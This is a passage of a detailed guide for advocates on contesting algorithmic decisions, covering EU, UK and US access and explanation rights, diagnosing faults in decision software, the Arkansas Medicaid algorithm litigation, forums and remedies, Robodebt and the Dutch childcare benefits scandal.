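The company's other argument is better. Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the Chapter III rules start only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date. "Operators" includes the organisations that use the systems. Read literally, this could exempt almost every Annex III system now in use from Article 86. The amendment's preamble presents the exemption mainly as relief for suppliers, which suggests that nobody meant it to remove a right to an explanation, but a preamble cannot override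 an article. Organisations whose high-risk systems are intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems' design does not change.

Article 86 of the AI Act is in force, but it may not yet apply to the systems people most want to ask about. Until a court settles the question, a request should rely first on Article 15 of the GDPR and cite Article 86 of the AI Act as an extra ground.

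An organisation that accepts its duty under Article 86 may also have few records to draw on. The AI Act's requirements for automatic logs and technical documentation are among the postponed rules. Even after they take effect, the Act will set minimum log contents only for those Annex III systems used for biometric identification, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*.

Article 85 lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, says that any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain. An advocacy group can therefore complain in its own name. BEUC recommends asking for the explanation first and using what it reveals in the complaint. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written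 after the July amendment, reports that several governments had not yet appointed the authorities they needed, so some countries may have nobody ready to receive a complaint.

### The UK and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can make significant decisions by software alone in more situations. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must give the person information about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

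These safeguards apply when a decision had no "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation should not be able to avoid them by having an official approve every recommendation without looking. People can still get a copy of their data, although the organisation only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. Since June 2026, organisations have had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days. UK courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet ruling but do not have to follow it.

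The US has no general equivalent of Article 15, and its most developed rules concern credit. A lender that turns down a completed application normally has 30 days to send a notice. The notice must either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. Federal rules don't let a lender simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

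If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and to disclose any credit score it used. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors in it. The applicant still cannot get the lender's own calculation, and neither could Stewart's rejected borrower.

California has gone further, but businesses that already use automated decision systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply with its rules. The rules cover significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, jobs and healthcare, in which software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Businesses subject to the state's privacy law will have to notify people before using the software and, on request, explain its logic and how they used its output about the person. People will be able to opt out, with some exceptions,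 including one for businesses that let people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. The rules do not cover government agencies.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have given people the right to reasons, correction of wrong data and an appeal to a human. The legislature delayed it, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, which keeps versions of these rights and is due to start on 1 January 2027. A person who is refused a flat in Denver in December 2026 therefore cannot use either law yet. Advocates should check the start date before citing the law because it has changed often.

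### Asking for someone else, and getting past trade secrets

A helper generally needs only the affected person's written permission to request their data under Article 15 of the GDPR or to make most requests under California's privacy law. The organisation may check that the permission is real, so it helps if the affected person signs a short letter that names the helper, authorises the helper to receive the data, and covers any company that supplied a score.

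If a request fails, Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise an organisation to complain to the data protection authority or go to court for them. The organisation must be non-profit, have public-interest aims and be active in data protection. A debt charity or a patients' group may not meet the last condition, so it could make the original request but might have to pass the case to a specialist group after that. National law determines whether the organisation can also claim compensation for the person, and whether it can complain without anyone's authorisation.

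Companies often refuse requests by citing trade secrets. Dun & Bradstreet withheld its calculation logic and exact data sources on those grounds, according to *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, a commentary on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. The company relied on an Austrian law that generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a business secret.

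The EU court rejected a blanket exclusion of this kind. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, a company that believes the information contains a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right of access. An advocate who receives a "trade secret" refusal can ask the company which part is secret, request the rest at once, and ask when it will send the disputed part to the authority. The authority may still side with the company, and a ruling could come too late for the person's appeal. California, by contrast, lets businesses leave trade secrets out of their explanations.

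### Do people with evidence win more often?

Stewart collected 168 cases from 2012 to 2025, mostly American, in which someone challenged an algorithmic system through a court, a regulator or another formal channel. Stewart coded each case by whether the challengers had access to evidence about how the system worked or behaved. Among the 120 cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had full or partial access, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. The one success without access was in California, where public outcry and pressure from legislators reversed a mass lockout of unemployment claimants.

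The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Challengers with access succeeded in 92% to 94% of cases whether the organisation had explained itself well, partly or not at all. Challengers lost all four cases in which they had a detailed explanation but no access.

Stewart warns that the gap "almost certainly reflects selection effects". Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. Stewart's sampling method probably made this worse. Stewart took consent decrees, formal findings and settlements above $50,000 from the regulators' published actions, and nearly all of these count as successes by definition. Regulators can also demand records, so these successes are concentrated in the group with access.

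Some of the successes have little to do with an affected person contesting a decision. For example, Amazon abandoned a hiring tool after an internal audit, and a company that had exaggerated what its "robot lawyer" could do reached a settlement with the federal government.

Good representation is hard to separate from good evidence. Government agencies had access in all 34 of their resolved cases, so they have no cases without access to compare. Among people who had private lawyers or none, 17 of 23 succeeded with access and 1 of 9 without. This is the fairest comparison in the paper, and the gap is still large, but it rests on very few cases.

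The coding of "access" is a bigger problem. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that the system penalised applicants over 50, and no access if they could say only that it was biased. We would expect people with a specific claim to do better whether or not they had seen any records, so this rule would produce some link between access and success even if seeing the records didn't help.

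Stewart also records challengers as having full access in six American cases against online platforms, all of which failed. These cases are the main evidence for Stewart's theory that a challenger must pass two "gates", first getting evidence and then finding a law that recognises the claim. Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from many claims over what users post, is a barrier at the second gate. But the courts dismissed all six cases early, before the platforms had to hand over internal records, so it is hard to see how the challengers had full access.

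Stewart coded all the cases alone. Two weeks later, Stewart recoded 50 of them and gave 47 the same access rating. This shows that Stewart applied the rules consistently, but a second person might have applied them differently, especially one who did not know who had won.

The paper's list of cases contains 14 resolved cases without access, three more than the headline figure. This is probably because the main text describes the Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn cases as failures despite access, while the list marks them as having none. The gap in outcomes is large either way, but the list also shows why some challengers lost. Three of the 13 losses were cases against Uber and Lyft that ran into arbitration clauses, which keep disputes out of court. Two were complaints on which the US Federal Trade Commission took no action. In these five cases, the lack of a forum may explain both the missing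 evidence and the loss.

More of the cases without access are also unfinished (17 of 28). If half of those 17 succeeded, the success rate without access would rise from 9% to about a third.

The figure of 101 out of 109 is therefore a poor guide to one person's chances. The study does suggest that people rarely win a formal case against an algorithmic system unless they can say something specific about how it behaved, which is reason enough to ask for the records early. It cannot show how many more people would win if everyone got the records. It also leaves out many administrative appeals, including the kind that Caudill won without seeing her data.

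### A proposed right to test the software

Stewart wants affected people to have a right to make counterfactual queries of their choice, which means running the system again with one input changed to see whether the result changes.

Under the proposal, someone who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to a separate test system running the same version of the model that made the decision. They could run up to 50 queries. Each query would return a score, a margin of uncertainty and a percentile rank, but not the model's code or training data. If the organisation had not kept that version of the model, the law would presume in the person's favour.

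Stewart imagines Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whom a hiring system rejects because she scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This result would entitle her to an appeal in which the employer had to justify the difference, though it would not prove discrimination, and such results need to be read with care.

A real job applicant did something similar without any special right. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against job discrimination, the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected her application, then offered her an interview when she sent in the same details with a more recent date of birth. The company later settled the commission's lawsuit for $365,000. Doing this is too risky for most people, since giving false details to a lender or a benefits agency can be a crime, but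 a separate test system would remove that risk.

Fifty queries are probably enough to check a few suspicions. Stewart estimates that a standard set of tests for race, sex, age and disability would take 10 to 15 queries, and argues that 50 are too few to reconstruct a complex model. But people could pool their queries, and someone trying to evade a fraud detector needs only one weakness. For fraud detection and national security, Stewart would therefore keep the test system away from the public. Licensed representatives would examine it for the affected person, report only what the person needed for the challenge, and face professional penalties for misusing what they learned. Results about fraud could also be delayed until they were no longer useful to a fraudster.

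Organisations could cheat too, by making the test version behave better than the real one, as some carmakers did in emissions tests. Stewart proposes surprise inspections and logs that would show whether the two versions treated people differently. This would need a regulator with technical staff, and Stewart does not estimate what that would cost. Stewart does estimate that the test systems would add less than 10% to the cost of deployment, but bases this on what companies spend answering credit disputes and data requests, which are much simpler tasks.

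Many people would also struggle to decide what to test. Stewart suggests automatic tests with results in plain language, publicly funded testing services and trained staff in libraries, but accepts that most people may still need a professional. In the US, civil rights groups already send trained testers to landlords to check for discrimination, and Stewart expects that similar organisations would get the most out of the new right. EU law gives platform workers' representatives a right to an expert, but most other people who contest an automated decision would have to find their own.

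## Finding what went wrong

Once the reasons and records arrive, someone has to work out which part of the decision was wrong. Caudill's lawyers already knew which fact was missing from her file. Most people know less when they start, and the fault could be in the data, the written rules, the code or the model.

### Six faults, cheapest to check first

An advocate can start with the faults that the affected person can spot alone, and leave those that need a programmer or other people's records until later. The faults below are listed from easiest to hardest to check, which may have little to do with how common they are.

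| Fault | Evidence that shows it | Who can read the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data about the person | The file, next to a payslip, bank statement or medical record | The affected person |
| Wrong match to another person | Names, addresses or debts the person does not recognise | The affected person, then a database specialist to trace the cause |
| A rule that misstates the law | The written rule, next to the statute | A lawyer or an experienced benefits adviser |
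| A coding error | One case worked out by hand from the written rule, next to the software's result | Someone who knows the rule well, then a programmer |
| A model that is inaccurate or unfair for a group | Error rates for each group | A statistician with many people's records |
| A sound output used for the wrong purpose | A description of what the software predicts, next to the question the decision-maker had to answer | An advocate or a specialist in the subject, such as a doctor |

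If many people with the same illness or type of job complain at once, the advocate should check the rules and the code first, because separate typing mistakes would be unlikely to affect them all.

People should read the whole file, including entries they did not supply. Lenders collect some facts from public records, and Freiesleben and colleagues mention the risk that these belong to someone else with the same name. If so, correcting a single entry may not be enough, because the other person's data could return with the next update while the two records are still linked.

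A lawyer can find a rule that misstates the law without seeing any code, as long as the agency has written its rules down in words. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) cites the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron on Colorado, where coders put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system in the mid-2000s. Among other mistakes, the system refused Medicaid to pregnant women. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income, a rule that the law did not support.

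Even if the written rule is correct, the code may not follow it. Working out one case by hand can reveal a mismatch, though a programmer may have to find the cause. A matching result does not rule out a coding error, because some bugs appear only occasionally, as in the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software.

Checking a model usually requires access to the data behind it. Around 2011, Idaho introduced a new formula for home-care budgets, and some people's funds fell by as much as 42%. The state called the formula a trade secret, and appeals were little use. Richard Eppink, legal director of the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group, told Lecher that the officials who heard appeals would say it was "beyond my authority and my expertise" to question the result. The ACLU sued and discovered that the state had thrown away most of its original data because it was so flawed, then built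 the formula on the rest.

A model can also predict one thing accurately when the decision-maker needs to know something else. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) describes a tool from the company Optum that was supposed to find the patients with the most complex medical needs, but used the cost of their care as a measure of need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were just as ill, so the tool underestimated what Black patients needed. Researchers calculated that removing this bias would have given extra care to more than two and a half times as many Black patients. An advocate without statistical training could have asked what the tool predicted, and a doctor could have explained why cost was a poor measure of need, but measuring the harm took researchers with many patients' records.

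### A credit score with one wrong entry

Suppose a lender uses this formula and accepts anyone who scores at least 640:

Score = 600 + 2 × months at current address (at most 60) − 40 × missed payments

Lena has lived at her address for 40 months and has missed one payment. Her score should be 600 + 80 − 40 = 640, which is a pass. But the lender's file wrongly shows two missed payments, so her score is 600 and the lender refuses her.

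Three different counterfactual queries would each turn Lena's refusal into a pass:

| Change to the file | New score | What Lena would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 60 months at her address | 640 | She should wait 20 months and apply again. |
| No missed payments | 680 | The refusal was fair, because she did miss a payment. |
| One missed payment | 640 | The file is wrong, because she has missed only one. |

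All three answers are true, but only the last exposes the error. If the lender chooses which answer to send, Lena could spend 20 months waiting for a loan she already qualified for.

Huang and Grote adopt the term "explanation hacking" for when a decision-maker picks the explanation that suits its own interests. The lender could also mislead Lena without meaning to. Software that generates explanations often looks for the smallest change that would reverse the result, and there is no obvious way to decide whether 20 more months at an address is a smaller change than one fewer missed payment. Huang and Grote therefore want the affected person to choose the queries.

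For an error like this one, though, they recommend the simpler step of showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct. Lena would notice the extra missed payment at once. A query is still useful after that because it proves that correcting the entry would change the decision.

### Faults that queries miss

Now suppose Lena's file is correct, but a programmer typed 30 instead of 60 as the maximum number of months. Her score is 600 + 60 − 40 = 620, and the lender refuses her again. A query with 60 months also returns 620. That looks odd, but queries only show how the software behaves, so Lena can't tell that it is a mistake unless she has the lender's written rule.

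Queries are better at detecting direct discrimination. Huang and Grote argue that if changing only an applicant's race turns a rejection into an interview, the applicant has grounds to demand a review, even if some other change would have had the same effect. One query per characteristic may not be enough, because a system might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but interview her if she were a white man. If each characteristic has one alternative value, covering every combination takes three queries for two characteristics, 31 for five and 63 for six, which is more than the 50 Stewart would allow.

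Indirect discrimination is harder to find this way. Lena's lender does not use age or nationality, so there is nothing to change in a query. But it gives points for months at an address, which counts against young people who move often and immigrants who have just arrived. Showing that this is unfair would require the lender's records on many other applicants.

A model can also work well for most people and fail for one. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan, whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. A query shows that the rating depended on his diet. The pattern is reasonable in general, since vegan diets tend to be low in iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The query helps only if he knows enough about nutrition and his own illness to see why the pattern may not apply to him.

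Huang and Grote propose giving people a limited number of queries and a case worker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge to help choose them. They compare the case worker to a doctor who knows which changes in a patient's life to ask about when the patient has unexplained headaches. Queries are limited because enough of them could let someone copy the model or infer private information, but each query removed makes the person less likely to find the fault. Huang and Grote do not suggest a number or say how much of a burden would be tolerable. Their argument is philosophical and they did not test the proposal on anyone, so we don't yet know how often ordinary people would find anything, even with a case worker.

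### When the evidence is strong enough

Freiesleben and colleagues define more formally what a person has to show. They write the actual decision as d̂(x̃), meaning the result the model gave for the facts on file. They write d(x) for the decision that the same threshold would produce from the person's true facts and the true probability of, say, repayment. A decision is "epistemically contestable" when the two differ:

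d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x)

Most explanations cannot show that a person's own decision was wrong, even when they conflict with common sense. Under Lena's formula, someone with one missed payment and 40 months at an address passes, while someone with one missed payment and 39 months scores 638 and fails. If two people this similar ought to get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but the wrong one might be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for three popular explanation methods. At best, each method shows that the model makes a mistake in some case close to the person's.

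They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. The simplest is a wrong fact that changes the result. Lena can prove that she missed only one payment, and the lender's software passes her once her file is corrected. This argument depends on the model being correct, which the lender can hardly deny while using it.

Another kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a lender could have used any of ten models with the same overall accuracy, and seven would refuse an applicant while three would approve. Whichever answer is right, at least three of the ten models are wrong about this person, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This disagreement seems a better reason to review the decision than to reverse it, since most of the models refuse. Most advocates can't obtain this evidence, because the lender would have to train the other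 nine models.

The remaining kind is relevant evidence that the software didn't use, such as early drafts from a student whose work a detector has flagged as cheating. Yaojun's diagnosis would count too, if the model had no input for it. Advocates can often supply such evidence without seeing the model. But the decision-maker usually has no model that includes the new fact, so a person has to judge how much it matters.

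Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination and other ethical objections out of this definition. A query about race can therefore be a strong ground for a challenge, as Huang and Grote say, without meeting it.

### How lawyers found the errors in Arkansas

A Medicaid programme in Arkansas, later called ARChoices, paid for elderly and disabled people to have help at home. Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours each person got. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had 56 hours a week, which paid for his parents to look after him. In February 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services cut his hours to 32. Ethel Jacobs, who was about 90 and had advanced dementia, went from 46 hours to 35.

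*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Supreme Court of Arkansas, 2017) describes a system in which nurses still carried out a 286-question assessment, but an algorithm now used the answers to put each person in one of 23 tiers. Each tier had a fixed number of weekly hours of care, from 6 to 81, and a nurse could not move anyone to another tier. The plaintiffs said the department's data to May 2016 showed that 47% of recipients had lost hours and 43% had gained them. Louella Jones, whose hours fell from 40 to 19, testified that she had gone without food because she could not prepare meals, and had sat in soiled clothes.

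Ledgerwood contacted Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas. When De Liban asked about the cuts, nurses said that the computer had made them. Legal Aid sued in federal court in May 2016 on behalf of Ledgerwood and Jacobs, and only then learned how the algorithm worked. It used about 60 items from the assessment. For some people, scoring three instead of four on one item meant losing dozens of hours a month. De Liban began a list of "algorithmic absurdities", such as an amputee whom an assessor had recorded as having no foot problems. These examples made the tool look crude but did not show that Jacobs's result was wrong.

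At the trial that October, Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who had developed the algorithm, explained it to the court. To find out what had caused the cut in Jacobs's hours, De Liban asked whether Fries could sort a person's assessment into a category himself. Fries worked through Jacobs's answers, and after a break a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The state said it would restore her hours.

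The software supplier, the Center for Information Management, had used a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes. Fries later reported that this had hurt about 19% of recipients. A separate error in the code for cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. The supplier's president admitted the cerebral palsy error but said the company had thought it was using the right version for diabetes. Fries did not consider the diabetes omission an error and called the choice between versions "very, very marginal". New York had chosen the version without diabetes.

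A person with diabetes could perhaps have found the omission with a counterfactual query, by adding or removing the diagnosis and seeing that their hours stayed the same. But they would still have needed the other version of the algorithm to know that the diagnosis was supposed to affect their hours. *ARChoices* (Legal Aid of Arkansas), a workshop handout, gave clients an easier check by telling them to compare their assessment with the previous year's. If the answers are the same but the hours have fallen, the cause is probably a change in the method rather than in the person's health.

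Ordinary appeals did not uncover the errors. At one point before the ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds. Andy Davis reported in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that Ledgerwood won his appeal in June 2016 because the department had not properly explained the cut. The error affecting people with cerebral palsy came to light later. In emails that Lecher saw, officials discussed whether people who had not appealed had given up their right to challenge it. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a software fault that the department itself had missed.

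Finding the fault in court was expensive. Legal Aid asked for $151,560 in fees for the whole federal case, including the claims it lost. The judge accepted a rate of $200 an hour, which makes the request equal to about 758 hours of work, and awarded half the amount.

The algorithm sorted people into tiers by need, but the state chose how many hours of care people in each tier would get. Even with correct code, someone in the right tier could have had too little help.

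### What the courts ordered

The lawyers had found serious errors in the software, but the courts ruled mainly on notices. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016), Judge D. Price Marshall found that the department had not properly told Jacobs why it was cutting her hours, and could not cut them until it gave her specific reasons in writing. He rejected the claim that the department lacked ascertainable standards, meaning standards that people could find out and use. In the 2017 fee order, he called this claim "the core of the case".

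Jacobs died a week after the judgment. The judgment covered only her, but the department promised to improve its notices for everyone, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). The department did start listing which of a person's answers had changed since the previous year, but it also went back to using the algorithm.

Legal Aid sued again in January 2017, this time in a state court, for Ledgerwood and six others. It argued that the department had adopted the algorithm without telling the public. The department's official notice had not mentioned the algorithm, and a letter in December 2015 had assured recipients that they would "continue to receive the same services". Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped the department from cutting the seven people's hours, and the state supreme court upheld the order in November 2017. The order did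 not help thousands of other recipients, as a disability rights group pointed out in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Advocates in Arkansas at odds over Medicaid suit*.

In May 2018 Griffen banned the method for everyone until the department adopted it properly. The department brought it back under an emergency rule. Griffen blocked the rule and held the department in contempt of court. The supreme court reversed the contempt finding in 2019 because state law allowed emergency rules, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department "appears to have circumvented" Griffen's order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. By then the department had properly adopted a new rule and the lower court had lifted its ban, according to Justia's summary of a related 2019 ruling.

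De Liban's own account, *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, is more triumphant. It says a court threw out the algorithm and the legislature told the state to get rid of it. The legislature's instruction probably mattered more, because the department could satisfy the court by giving proper notice. De Liban also credits press coverage with forcing the state to fix errors in the software.

Arkansas switched to a different assessment in 2019. De Liban told The Markup that about 30% of the people who had qualified before no longer did under the new one. Three people sued because the department had reduced or ended their care while their appeals were pending. In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023). The department also agreed to continue people's care automatically when they appeal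 on time, unless they ask it not to.

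## Choosing a forum and a remedy

Ledgerwood won his appeal and Jacobs got her hours back, but Arkansas kept using the algorithm for everyone else. Someone who has found the fault in a decision still has to choose where to challenge it, and that choice limits the remedies they can get.

### What each forum can do

The table shows what usually happens, though local law can change any of the entries.

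| Forum | Cost and time | Can it see inside the system? | Can it bind the decision-maker? | Can it help others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Free; usually weeks | In principle, but the reviewer may see only the result | Yes, because the decision-maker can replace its own decision | Only if the decision-maker looks for similar cases |
| External review | Free or cheap; days to months | Rarely; it works mostly from the person's file | Often, for that one decision | Rarely |
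| Tribunal | Free or cheap; months | It can ask for evidence, but may lack technical staff | Yes, often by making a fresh decision | Sometimes, if later cases follow its ruling |
| Regulator | Free; months to years | Often, because it can demand records | It can order changes or impose fines, but may not replace the decision | Yes |
| Court | Expensive without free legal help; months to years | Yes, if the judge orders disclosure | Yes, though it may only send the case back | Yes, through precedent or a group case |

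*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) takes Australian administrative law as a model for challenges to algorithms. That law distinguishes merits review from judicial review. In a merits review, the reviewer considers the facts, the law and the policy, and can make a new decision. In a judicial review, the court considers only whether the decision-maker acted lawfully. If the decision-maker did not, the court can order it to decide again, but cannot make the decision itself.

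A person with a wrong fact on file is therefore better off seeking a merits review, because if a court finds only that the decision letter was defective, they may receive a better letter but still be refused, much as in Arkansas. If the rule is unlawful, a court is often the better choice, since officials and some tribunals have to apply the rule as it stands. An ombudsman can look for faults that no single file would reveal, but often cannot force a change.

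### The usual order and the deadlines

Most systems expect people to ask for an internal review first, then go to an external reviewer or tribunal, and go to court only as a last resort. If someone skips the internal review, the next body may refuse to hear the case.

Each step has its own deadline. A Universal Credit claimant who loses the internal review normally has one month to appeal to a tribunal. In the Netherlands, people have six weeks to object to a government decision and another six to take the result to court. Patients with US marketplace plans have 180 days to appeal to the insurer, then four months to request an external review. If their condition is urgent, they can request both at once, and the external reviewer must answer within 72 hours.

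Like a request for data, a complaint to a regulator usually does not pause the deadline for an appeal, so an advocate should file the appeal first. The complaint can then run alongside it.

### Keeping payments or care going

Winning an appeal after a year does little for someone who lost their home in the second month. Some schemes automatically continue a benefit while an appeal is pending. In US Medicaid, the state must generally keep providing a service if the person asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, which can be only about ten days after the notice. The state may ask for the cost back if the person loses, so an advocate should explain this risk before they decide.

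If a challenge does not automatically pause the decision, the person can ask a judge for an interim order, which keeps things as they are until the case ends. Judges typically look for a reasonable case and serious harm that money could not repair later. Louella Jones's testimony that she had gone without food is the kind of evidence that shows such harm, whereas a delayed refund is usually not enough. In the Netherlands, an objection does not normally suspend a decision, so a parent facing a repayment demand has to file an objection and then separately ask a court for interim relief.

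Interim orders work better for people who are losing a benefit than for people who never had it. Bradley Ledgerwood could ask a judge to keep his care hours where they were. A first-time applicant would be asking the judge to grant the benefit before deciding whether they qualify, so an urgent review is often more realistic.

### What to ask for

People often ask only for a new decision, which may leave much of the harm unrepaired, but they can ask for several of these remedies together.

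| Remedy | Example | What it may leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| New decision | The lender approves Lena after correcting her missed payments | The same error in the credit agency's file |
| Back payment | TennCare backdates Caudill's cover | The care she went without |
| Correction of the record | A credit agency removes someone else's debt | Refusals by other companies that relied on it |
| Compensation | An agency pays for the interest on a loan the person took out to survive | The faulty rule |
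| Apology | An agency admits that it wrongly treated someone as a fraudster | Any financial loss |
| Change to the system | The supplier corrects the code | Everyone whom the old code refused |
| Reopening past cases | The agency recalculates every decision the fault affected | People it can no longer trace |

A new decision helps only if it doesn't repeat the fault in the first one. Lyons and her co-authors ask whether a decision-maker that wrongly used an input could decide again without it. This is simple if the input was a wrong address, but a model trained with the input may not work without it, and a human may then have to make the decision.

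Most forums grant the remedies at the top of the table more readily than those at the bottom. A tribunal hearing one person's appeal may have no power to reopen anyone else's case. The person can still ask the decision-maker how many other people the fault affected, and pass the answer to a regulator or an ombudsman, or report that none came.

### When a human reviewer adds little

People tend to ask for a human reviewer because running the same software on the same file again will normally give the same answer. But a reviewer who sees only the software's output has little basis for correcting it. Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 refusals are wrong. A reviewer who sees only the word "refused" and a standard reason cannot tell which ones. Reversing 50 refusals at random would correct about five errors and introduce about 45 new ones. In practice, the reviewer will probably reverse almost none,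 because agreeing with the software is quicker and easier to defend.

The reviewer needs information the software lacked, such as a payslip, a medical report or the person's own account, and the authority to act on it. The Idaho officials who heard home-care appeals thought they lacked that authority. It may also help if the reviewer reads the documents and forms a view before looking at the score.

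People value human review even when they know nothing about how well it works. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices, each between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which safeguards they offered.

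| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human decides, with suggestions from AI | 28.7 points |
| A human decides among those the AI lets through | 25.7 points |
| A human looks again after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
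| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 points |

The value job seekers placed on a second look hardly changed with the system's error rate. If they wanted it only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more in systems that made more of them. A review that catches half of all wrongful rejections would reverse the rejections of 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at the lowest error rate and 15 at the highest. Wang and colleagues think people may value such a procedure partly for its own sake. However, their description did not mention how often the second look succeeded, so respondents may have imagined very different success rates.

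*Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests another explanation, that people see human reviewers as easier to influence than software. It found a stronger preference for human reviewers among people who want more control over their lives. But persuading a reviewer helps only if the reviewer can change the result. Rejected borrowers in an earlier study, which Wang and colleagues cite, cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Type and speed seem the better things to ask about when choosing a forum.

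### From one complaint to a group remedy

Advocates can start by pooling files with their clients' consent, recording the date, the reason given, the facts in dispute and the outcome of each case in the same format. Thirty refusals that cite the same missing document suggest a systemic fault, meaning an error in a rule, dataset or model that affects many people in the same way. The clients should still file their own appeals on time, because discovering a pattern later does not reopen a missed deadline.

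A test case asks a court to decide a shared question through one person's claim. It is cheaper than suing for everyone, but the decision-maker can end it by giving that person what they want. This happened with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used averaged income to calculate welfare debts. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government cancelled her debt, which left the court with little to rule on. Lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid then continued with another client, Deanna Amato, and the government conceded that November that her debt was unlawful. In 2020 it announced refunds for hundreds of thousands of people and settled a class action. An advocate planning a test case should have a second client ready and should tell both clients that they are free to accept a good offer.

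In a class action or representative action, one case covers many people from the start, as in Tennessee. EU law lets approved organisations sue traders on behalf of consumers, including for breaches of the AI Act. These actions are only against traders, so someone contesting a benefit decision would have to rely on national law. Unions can also bring cases. Lyons, Velloso and Miller describe how twelve Houston teachers and their union successfully argued that the teachers could not meaningfully challenge dismissals based on a secret scoring method.

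Organisations can complain to a regulator without suing anyone. European digital rights groups called for this in EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, when the draft AI Act gave affected people no rights. The groups argued that an individual would struggle to prove indirect discrimination by a system they could not see. The final Act lets organisations complain, but a complaint may lead to a fine or a corrected system without compensating the people harmed.

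### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to the money. In 2014 an anti-fraud team suspected a childminder agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of the families who used it, without first examining each family's case. Officials asked for documents, often without saying which ones were missing. They also read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the cost could lose the whole year's benefit. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

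Many of the families went to Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency. A single file seemed to show only a parent with incomplete paperwork. With many files, she could see that the authority had treated the families as a group and that many of the parents had a second nationality. This was the simplest form of pooling files, and it required no access to software.

In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Fair play, not power play"), about 232 of the families. It found the authority's approach disproportionately harsh and recommended an apology and compensation. The government accepted much of the criticism but did not compensate the families. Sandra Palmen, now the minister responsible for redress, was then a civil service lawyer and among the officials who warned early that parents were suffering an injustice, according to NPO Radio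 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

The courts did not help much either, because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. MPs and journalists kept asking questions, and in November 2019 an advisory committee recommended compensation. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the judges. The government resigned in January 2021.

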